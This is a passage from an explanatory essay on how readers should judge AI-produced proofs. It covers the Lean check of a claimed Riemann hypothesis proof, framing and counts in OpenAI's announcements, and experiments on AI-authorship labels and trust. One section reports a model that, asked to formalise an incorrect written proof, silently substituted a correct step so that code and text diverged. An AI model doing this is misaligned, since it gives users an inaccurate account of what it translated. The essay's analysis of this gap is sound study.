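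On 21 November, about a day after the announcement, the people who develop and use Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of Buzzard's questions:

| Question | What they checked | How |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The code uses the statement already in Mathlib | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
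| Does the code compile? | All of it compiles without errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The theorem in the code matches Mathlib's exactly | Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, with a separate file containing only the statement |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Every checker accepted the exported proof | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers in different programming languages |

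The statement was already in the library, so it was easier to check than Axiom's classification of groups. Nobody had to wonder whether Alpöge or Claude had chosen a convenient definition.

The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge had also claimed the generalized version. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, examined both. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they mean what Alpöge said they mean. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran everything through the kernel again. He then used Nanoda to check the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems. All four checks finished without errors on 21 November, and Rubinstein published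 his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

Claude was also involved in some of the checking, since it had written con-leche and Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run his checks. But a reader who doesn't trust Claude can rely on nanoda instead of con-leche and run the programs without Claude's help. The argument for the theorem doesn't depend on believing any statement by Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

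The formula for updating belief shows why so many repetitions were useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the schoolteacher gives the announcement one chance in a thousand of being right. If the check passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in 100,000, a pass should raise her credence to 99%. But if she thinks there is a 1% chance that the company botched or faked the check, a pass should raise it to only 9%. Once dozens of unconnected people have run the check and got the same file, a botched or faked check is far less plausible. If she lowers that chance to one in 100,000, her credence should be 98%.

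An enthusiast who started at 50% would have been 99% sure even with the 1% doubt, so the public check made the biggest difference to people who trusted Anthropic and its model least. The check was also fast, whereas mathematicians usually take months to check an important proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Masullo's draft, which Vakil posted on the same day, came with no code that readers could run.

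Repeating the check soon became easier. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein ran it through comparator and six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. He ran the check without a sandbox because his university's computers didn't allow it, but Sutherland ran it with one and got the same result.

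### The Lean proof and the written proof

Alpöge published no written proof, so there was none to confuse with the Lean proof. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof for its Navier–Stokes result in September. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof shows that the theorem is correct, but not that the written proof is.

Their simplest example is the polynomial

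$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, as anyone can see by trying $x = 0$: the polynomial equals 1 there, but the product equals −1. The model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, instead, and Lean accepted the result. The user now had a wrong proof on paper and a right one in Lean.

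When an AI system has to turn a written proof into code that compiles, the code can depart from the proof. The system revises the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the code still follows the written argument. If a written step is wrong, the system can only succeed by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's written proof and Lean proof differ. One is an estimate of how smooth a certain function is. To control the function's first $m$ derivatives, the written version uses $m+4$ derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses $m+5$, so the Lean version assumes more and proves a weaker estimate. The other is a bound on an effect of the fluid's pressure. The Lean version contains an additional quantity and reaches the bound by a different method.

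They don't claim that either written step is wrong. The difference in derivatives may be harmless, because the functions involved have as many derivatives as anyone needs. Lean has also confirmed that the weaker estimate is enough for the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate in another paper can't cite the Lean proof for it and has to check the written argument.

The paper also contains a theoretical result that translating mathematical text faithfully is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so people may still be able to compare a particular paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did so for two estimates, with help from GPT-6 Astra, although they found the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming. Their more useful, practical advice is that written proofs that come with Lean code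 still need the same peer review as others. A company could also make checking easier for readers by listing which numbered results in a paper its Lean code proves as stated.

### Proofs that nobody can read

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote about the Riemann hypothesis and two other AI-assisted results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* lists the three from most to least "digested". A result about an idealised fluid comes first because it had both a human-readable proof and a Lean version. The Riemann hypothesis, by far the most famous of the three, comes last.

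The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this is a serious defect. In *After Math* (2026), they had already asked what would be left of mathematics if AI "solved" it as it is said to have solved chess and Go. After Alpöge's announcement, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. To prove a new theorem, mathematicians have usually had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and others could then learn those ideas and build on them.

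They also argue that a readable proof gives a special kind of reason to believe a theorem. Mathematicians often take each other's word for results outside their own fields, but in principle anyone can check a proof without trusting anybody. A human reader can't check the 17 million lines this way, so someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of them is relying on software and on the people who ran it.

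The lack of a readable proof is a loss for number theorists, who might have been able to follow one. But they can check the result without taking Alpöge's word for it. A number theorist can read the statement in Mathlib, run the code on her own machine, and choose among the 36 checkers that Breitner counts in a public collection, or write her own. She still has to trust software, but not any particular person. Human-readable proofs aren't always easier to verify in practice, as the referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture found.

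Hardly anything changes for the schoolteacher. She couldn't have followed a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so she would have had to rely on experts anyway. She may even be better off, because far more people can run a program than can judge a long argument in number theory.

The best reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that knowing a theorem is true is valuable even without understanding why. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Those conclusions now hold, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use them. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard accepts that an explanation is missing, but he also takes the theorem to be true.

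De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean proof doesn't do everything mathematicians want from a proof, but "empty" is too strong, because it does one of those things extremely well. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. He especially values giving a result its "right proof rather than its first proof".

Some of that work began within days. On 22 November Rubinstein posted the second draft of a 265-page guide to the proof, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is meant to explain the argument in the style of classical number theory. So far it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and doesn't fully prove any of them. In an ordinary paper, those gaps would leave the theorem unproved, but here they are parts of a correct proof that nobody has yet explained.

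## How wording, counts and timing affect belief

If two descriptions of a result contain the same information, a reader should be equally confident after reading either. The Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have been just as strong if Alpöge had called his result a curiosity. But wording is often informative. If a company writes "solved" only when it has a checked proof, and "may have solved" otherwise, its choice of verb is evidence about whether it has one. If a press office writes "solved" about everything, the word is uninformative, as is approval from Ames, the reviewer who approves every proof.

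Framing misleads people when they conclude more than the facts support, and this can happen even if every sentence they read is true.

### "Listed as open" and "previously unsolved"

In mid-October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. The model had found the ten solutions in published papers, but many readers thought it had proved ten new theorems.

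Weil called the ten problems "previously unsolved", which was false. He was passing on a post by Mark Sellke, who had run thousands of GPT-5 queries with Mehtaab Sawhney and had written, correctly, that the problems were *listed* as open. The list is a website run by Thomas Bloom, who marks a problem as open when he doesn't personally know of a solution.

Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had made a similar claim, deleted his too and apologised. Bubeck said he hadn't meant to mislead anyone and confirmed that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

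The ten theorems were true and no mathematics had to be withdrawn, but a reader who believed Weil's post would have wrongly thought that GPT-5 had proved them. Ten new proofs would have been a good reason to expect more from the model, but ten successful literature searches, though useful to mathematicians, are weak evidence that it can prove anything. If she never saw the correction, she would have read OpenAI's next announcement with too high a prior.

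The mistake was easy to make because mathematicians use "found" both for inventing a proof and for coming across one in a journal. The correction came quickly because Bloom knew the list better than anyone. A similar claim about problems that nobody keeps track of could go uncorrected for years.

### A "peer-reviewed" paper

In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its system, the AI Scientist, had produced its first peer-reviewed scientific publication. The machine-learning paper described a training method that didn't work as hoped. People chose the broad topic, and the system generated the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

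The reviewers were assessing papers for a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Sakana had arranged the test with the organisers, who told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger number that the system had written. The reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two didn't get in. Sakana then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, so the workshop never published it.

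Sakana disclosed all this itself. It also said that workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conference, and that none of the three papers met Sakana's own standard for the main conference. But people who saw only the headline could easily have thought it referred to a journal.

Given the acceptance rate, one accepted paper out of three proves little. If each paper has a 65% chance of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, at least one will get in 96% of the time. Even if each has only a 30% chance, at least one will get in 66% of the time. Sakana could therefore have expected about one acceptance from three papers somewhat worse than the workshop's usual submissions. It is still a real achievement for a program, since the reviewers didn't know which papers it had written. But they were deciding whether a short paper was worth discussing at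 a workshop, and nobody reran the experiments as part of the review.

### A press call before the proof

The Euler equations describe a fluid without internal friction, and mathematicians regard them as a step towards the Navier–Stokes equations. On the evening of Monday 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted that he and Levent Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that the pair posted preprints on this and two related problems, with Lean code that anyone could run.

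At a press briefing on Tuesday, OpenAI told reporters that about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up too. When The Next Web wrote its article, OpenAI hadn't published the proof, and Buckmaster said he hadn't seen it. OpenAI's post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), has the same date and links to a written proof and a Lean version. Reporters therefore heard about the result only hours before outsiders could check it.

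During those hours, the public had only OpenAI's word that the proof had passed Lean. In the earlier calculation, a 10% doubt about whether a strict check was real kept the schoolteacher's credence at 69% instead of 96%. Outsiders could start to remove that doubt once the code was public. Someone reading on Tuesday morning therefore had good reason to be less confident than someone reading that night, although the proof was the same.

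The certainty of the headlines didn't match the strength of the evidence. On Tuesday, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) stated the result as fact in its headline, though the article adds the condition "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* uses "claims" in its headline, but its first sentence says that someone has solved the problem. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) had the most cautious headline, yet it came a day later, when the Lean code was already public, so a teacher who judged the evidence by the headlines would have thought it had weakened.

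Two weeks later, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, treated the problem as solved and reported mathematicians' complaints that they had learned little from the solution. But the early articles are still online, and someone who reads The Next Web's today could think that OpenAI never released the proof.

The timing also matters to a dispute over credit. In a statement on 7 September, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and then used their method on the full problem. He also asked whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. He says he felt pressed about publication and authorship in calls on 6 September, including to exclude Alpöge because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He says he took some remarks in the calls as threats to his career.

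OpenAI denies using the pair's work and disputes his account. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof", and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. OpenAI also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release.

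Some of the facts fit both accounts. Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed that method, so OpenAI's model could have learned it from their work. OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, and Bubeck says the model developed the proof over the following weekend. Buckmaster says the news had already reached the company by then.

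OpenAI could also have heard that the problem was within reach without seeing any of the pair's work. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

The dispute affects how much of the achievement readers should credit to the model, but not whether the theorem is true. Outsiders can't determine the model's share of the credit by running code, because the relevant records belong to OpenAI and the calls were private.

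### 722 manuscripts and 372 results

OpenAI published its next large release at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 6 October 2026. It gave figures for how much its model had attempted and produced, but these are counts of different things, and some soon changed.

| Date | Figures |
|---|---|
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems posed |
| 7 October | OpenAI withdraws three manuscripts, leaving 719 |
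| 8 October | Revisions to more than a dozen manuscripts |
| 9 October (date of report) | Lean proofs of 300 main results, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts |
| 12 November (date of report) | About 290 papers with Lean code, including about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem |

The last row comes from Kevin Buzzard's audit. The row above it comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

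Counting papers can lead readers to overestimate how many problems were solved. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* describes "722 research papers with AI-created solutions", which many readers would take to mean 722 solved problems. The papers were about 372 problems, and OpenAI claimed to have completely solved 63% of those, or about 234, which is about a third of the number of papers.

The share of manuscripts with Lean proofs is just as easy to get wrong. It is 42% (300 of 719), but someone who reads that OpenAI had 372 results and had formalised 300 of them could conclude that a computer had checked 81%. Removing from the 300 the papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem lowers the share to about 35%, using Buzzard's approximate figures.

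OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions formal versions of "many" proofs but gives no totals and no warning about errors. Both are in the repository where OpenAI posted the papers. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the repository's introduction warns that some results without a Lean proof may be wrong.

Chen put that warning in the headline, which few others did. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) had a neutral headline and gave the number of attempts, roughly 4,000, directly below it. In the same position, Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) gave OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That detail makes the model sound impressive but doesn't help readers judge whether a proof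 is right.

At least one result may have needed far more computing than the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One of the most famous papers in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. Leech and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took much more computing than average.

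Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's report that Lean had already verified many of the results, which were therefore "all but certain to be correct". That is fair for a result whose Lean code states the right theorem. But most of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, and a hurried reader might assume the phrase applies to them too.

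The zeta function paper does have one. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake in the statement. The same release includes a 62-page paper claiming that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That paper depended on two other new results from the release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it on 10 October. Each paper adds one to the total, but the teacher should have been much more confident in the zeta function paper.

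Dependence between papers also explains the withdrawals. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error caused all three, by invalidating an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A critic could say that OpenAI had to start withdrawing papers within a day, and a supporter could say that 99.6% of the manuscripts were not withdrawn. Neither statement gives a good estimate of the error rate, because people could read only a small part of the release in one day.

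With thousands of attempts, even a good review can let through many wrong proofs, and these will be concentrated in the papers that Lean doesn't cover. Suppose that 74 of the 372 published results were wrong (an invented figure). All 74 would be among the results without a valid Lean proof, so if Lean covered half of the 372, about two in five of the rest would be wrong. The 4,000 in The Express Tribune's subheading is therefore more useful to a sceptical reader than the 372, provided she also knows which results a computer has checked.

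Readers can't easily fill this gap by reading the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Lee also asked one of OpenAI's older models about the release, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the result unless the model could identify a faulty step for somebody to check.

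### From press release to news story

These cases show how readers could go wrong, but not how often exaggeration spreads. The best-known measurements of that are from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles they described and with 668 resulting news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the article, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

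| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, when the release did | News stories that had it, when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release was exaggerated, the odds of exaggeration in the news were 6.5 times as high for advice, 20 times as high for causal claims and 56 times as high for animal research. The last figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211. The researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

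Journalists often work quickly from the press release, and copying is the simplest explanation for much of the pattern. But the study was observational, so some of the association could have other causes. For example, a press officer and a journalist might independently draw the same unsupported conclusion from a finding about chocolate and memory.

An AI company may announce a result before anyone outside has a paper to compare it with, while a university press officer usually has a published article that limits what the release can say. This could make the companies' announcements more misleading, but specialists may also correct them sooner. Mathematicians corrected Weil's post very quickly, and few health press releases get that much attention from specialists. Nobody has measured which difference matters more.

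### Whether caveats cost attention

Sumner and colleagues' second study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), found that press releases with caveats were no less likely to get news coverage, although a press officer might leave caveats out for fear that journalists will lose interest. The odds that a news story contained a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one. The study covered 1,250 news stories and 996 releases, 534 of them newly added from journals and the rest from the earlier sample.

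A randomised trial gives better evidence about cause. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases. They randomly assigned each release to have a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause, both, or neither. About 53% of the releases assigned a statement got news coverage, compared with 56% of the others, which is not a clear difference.

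The effects on what journalists wrote were small when the researchers compared the groups as assigned. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the press release was meant to match it, and 52% of the time when it wasn't. But press offices didn't always make the changes, and some releases in the comparison group were already cautious. When the researchers compared releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% for releases that matched the evidence and 32% for those that didn't. That comparison is less reliable because the groups were no longer random. Press officers who accept cautious wording may differ from those who refuse it, and so may the studies they write about.

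In experiments reported in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Lewis Bott and colleagues (2019) gave people news stories with and without caveats. The caveats made the stories seem more cautious without making them less interesting. This suggests that OpenAI could have put its warning about errors in the October announcement without losing many readers. But a mathematical release by a famous company is very different from a health story, and a warning might do the company more harm when investors are reading too.

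### Simpler summaries

David Markowitz of Michigan State University tested wording more directly by varying the text while keeping the research the same. *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* (Dolan, 2025) describes his three studies. In the first, software compared the technical and lay summaries of more than 34,000 articles in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The lay summaries were only slightly simpler.

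Markowitz then had ChatGPT-4 write lay summaries for 800 of the abstracts. In the second study, 274 people in the United States read summaries by the model and by the scientists, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI-written summaries as clearer and their authors as more trustworthy and credible but slightly less intelligent. They also tended to mistake the AI's summaries for human work.

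In the third study, 250 people each read summaries from five of 20 pairs. People who had read an AI-written summary answered more questions about the research correctly and described its findings in more detail. But the kind of summary made no significant difference to how trustworthy or credible people found the authors.

Dolan's headline says that AI "boosts public trust in scientists", but only one of the two experiments found this. The article reports the other result near the end and doesn't give the size of either effect. The results suggest that simpler wording helped people understand and may have made them slightly more trusting. Participants rated the authors, so the ratings don't directly show how strongly they believed the findings.

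Readers who understand a summary better can better judge the research, if the summary is accurate. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as "the treatment is effective" where the scientists had written that it was effective in the patients they studied.

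DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with expert-written summaries of the same medical articles, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

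The study didn't test whether readers believed the broader conclusions. But dropping a qualification is one of the easiest ways to simplify a sentence, and in mathematics it can produce a different theorem, as when a summary of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result leaves out the outside force.

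## Experiments on labels for AI authorship and human review

Researchers measure how much trust depends on who supposedly wrote or checked a text by showing everyone the same text and randomly varying the label. Any consistent difference in the ratings must then come from the label. Most of these experiments use news stories or health advice rather than mathematics, but the participants are in much the same position as the schoolteacher, since few could check the claims themselves.

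### The same text with an AI label

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The participants came from a random sample of postal addresses, so they represent the public better than the volunteers in most such studies. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower than the others did on a 5-point scale, a difference of 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but the label made no clear difference to their support for it.

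Some of this penalty may have come from unfamiliarity. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. The explanation reduced the penalty, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their figures imply a penalty of about 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about generative AI, so the penalty may be different now.

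*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an American experiment in which 1,601 people read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive or accurate they found the message.

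Differences in labels and sample sizes may explain why the two results differ. "Expert AI model" is a more flattering label than "ChatGPT", and the American sample was less than half the size of the British one, so it could more easily have missed a small effect. The label did not change people's opinions of the policy in either experiment, so people can apparently rate an AI-written text as slightly less accurate and still be just as persuaded by it.

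Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the true author as well as the label. Each of their 142 participants read six answers to health questions, written either by health professionals or by the language model GPT-4. Three of the six carried the label "human professional" and three the label "AI", whoever had really written them. The average trust ratings, on a 5-point scale, were:

| True author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
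|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Labeling an answer as human raised its score by about 0.22 points. GPT-4's answers scored 0.08 points higher overall than the professionals', so participants liked the model's writing but rated it lower when they thought a model had written it. Nine in ten participants were under 35, and everyone saw both labels, which may have made them focus more on the difference.

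Researchers in China tested whether an AI label helps people tell true claims from false ones. In spring 2024 they showed 433 people eight short posts about food and health, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. A red notice at the top of some posts, chosen at random, identified them as AI-generated. The notice made accurate posts seem about 0.2 points less credible on a 5-point scale, but it made false posts seem more credible. Eight posts on two topics are too few to show that labels generally have this effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a label that lowers trust in accurate texts also makes readers more careful.

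### Labels on scientific work

In an early experiment, reported in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, Niszczota and Conway (2023) told 402 Americans about a distinguished senior researcher who had delegated part of a project, but did not show them any research. In one version, the work went to a PhD student with two years' experience, and in the other to a large language model such as ChatGPT.

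People expected the language model's work to be less accurate and trusted the researcher less with future projects. The differences were −0.85 and −0.80 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Ratings were lower for all five parts of research that Niszczota and Conway asked about, from coming up with ideas to analysing the statistics.

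These effects are much larger than those in the British news experiment, but participants could judge only the choice of assistant. It was also quite reasonable in 2023 to expect worse research from ChatGPT than from a trained PhD student. Only 38% of the participants had ever used ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a system that has since proved famous theorems.

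In February 2024, German researchers gave 1,059 people the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". On a 7-point scale, participants rated the information's credibility at 4.96 for the chatbot and 5.38 for the scientist. The gap in the source's trustworthiness was slightly wider, with the chatbot rated 5.11 and the scientist 5.64.

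The same researchers had earlier tested a warning that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. Among 508 people, the warning had no clear effect on how much they trusted the chatbot or believed its information. More than half failed a question about whether they had received information about the data sources, so many may not have noticed the warning. But the warning had no clear effect among the rest either.

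Specialists may react differently. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people who knew machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. Participants read abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, the original after editing by a language model, and one that the model had written from the full paper. Half the participants knew which version they were reading and the others had to guess, which they did no better than chance. Their average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, were:

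| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Original edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written entirely by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the increase in trust with disclosure was for abstracts that a person had originally written. Trust in abstracts that a model wrote entirely rose only from 0.51 to 0.54, which hardly supports their suggestion that disclosure itself raises trust even in those. When participants later compared all three versions, 55% of those who knew the authorship chose the edited one, while the others had no clear preference.

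The sample is too small to be conclusive, and the readers who had to guess were also looking for signs of AI, which may have made them more suspicious of everything they read. But the pattern suggests that people who know the field don't mind AI assistance much when they know a researcher was involved. It is therefore important to find out how mentioning a person affects how readers judge a text that AI wrote.

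### Adding a person to the label

In *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, Matveev and Matveeva (2026) gave 183 students in Moscow the same AI-written passage about superconductors. A third of them saw no label. The others saw a label at the end, either "AI-generated" or "AI-generated, human-edited".

| Label | Trust in the text (1–7) | Willingness to use or share it (1–7) |
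|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| AI-generated | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| AI-generated, human-edited | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The words "human-edited" almost completely removed a very large loss of trust among the students. They understood the passage about equally well whichever label they saw.

Some of the article's statistics are inconsistent. For example, its test of the small difference in trust between no label and "human-edited" gives a value of 0.32, while its averages imply about 1.2. Neither value is statistically significant. But with only about 60 students in each group, the true penalty remaining after adding "human-edited" could be as large as half a point.

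Even if the result is right, the students were trusting a vague phrase. A company could truthfully call a text "human-edited" whether a physicist had checked every claim or a copy editor had corrected the punctuation without verifying the content.

A larger pair of experiments found that people didn't trust AI medical advice more when the label also named a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people answers to four medical questions, on topics such as giving up smoking. They labelled the answers as the work of a doctor, an AI, or both together. The first experiment had 1,050 participants from many countries, and the second had 1,230 from the United Kingdom.

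In the first experiment, people rated the same answers as more reliable when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as an AI's (*d* = 0.28) or as joint work (*d* = 0.29). They found answers with the AI and joint labels equally reliable. The second experiment had the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought an AI was involved. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a doctor had edited them and checked their medical accuracy, so only the joint label was true.

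Reis and colleagues also offered participants in the second experiment a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% saved it when the label named a doctor, 18.5% when it named an AI and 23% when it named both. These differences weren't statistically significant, so the lower ratings didn't stop people from wanting to try the AI. However, saving a link takes almost no effort and is very different from taking medical advice.

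It isn't clear why human involvement restored trust in the Moscow study but not in these experiments. People may have higher standards for medical advice than for a passage about superconductors. The wording of the labels is a less likely explanation, because participants in the second medical experiment were told that the joint answers came from a chatbot and were "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which implies a stronger check than "human-edited" does.

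Other research on medical AI also conflicts with the result. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, lists sixteen articles suggesting that people trust an AI's decisions more when a professional validates them. In three of the studies, patients were more likely to trust an AI if their own clinical team endorsed it. The doctor in the experiments by Reis and colleagues was anonymous. The experiments were large enough to be good evidence about anonymous doctors, but they are not good evidence about people whom a reader already has reason to trust.

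*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 1,502 American adults judged advice from a named health worker, "Nurse Dobson", from a specialised "AI nurse" or from ChatGPT. They rated the credibility of two pieces of advice, one about diet and one about chest pain, on a 5-point scale. The average rating was 3.53 for Nurse Dobson, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Telling people that the AI nurse had special training on medical data didn't raise its rating.

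What the advice said affected its credibility about as much as its source did, although Landrum and colleagues put more emphasis on the advice. People rated advice that fitted common sense at 3.46 and advice that was accurate but surprising at 3.12, and the difference was larger for chest pain than for diet. Readers may therefore doubt an announcement because its result is surprising, even if the result was checked well.

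Telling people that someone uses AI can also lower their trust in that person. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 points when they read nothing about AI, 3.66 when they read that the doctor used it for administration, and 3.61 when they read that the doctor used it for treatment. Readers could similarly have less trust in named reviewers of AI-generated proofs if they see the reviewers as collaborators rather than checkers.

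Trust also depends on how a label describes the AI's role. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports two experiments that University of Zurich researchers ran with nearly 2,000 people. The label "AI-generated" lowered trust in headlines, whether true or false and whether written by a person or an AI. Readers assumed it meant that an AI had written the whole article. In another experiment, which also tested the label "AI-assisted", 415 people found texts labelled "AI-generated" the least credible and those labelled "AI-influenced" the most credible. OpenAI's statement that a model found the proofs and people then wrote the manuscripts is much more informative than any of these labels.

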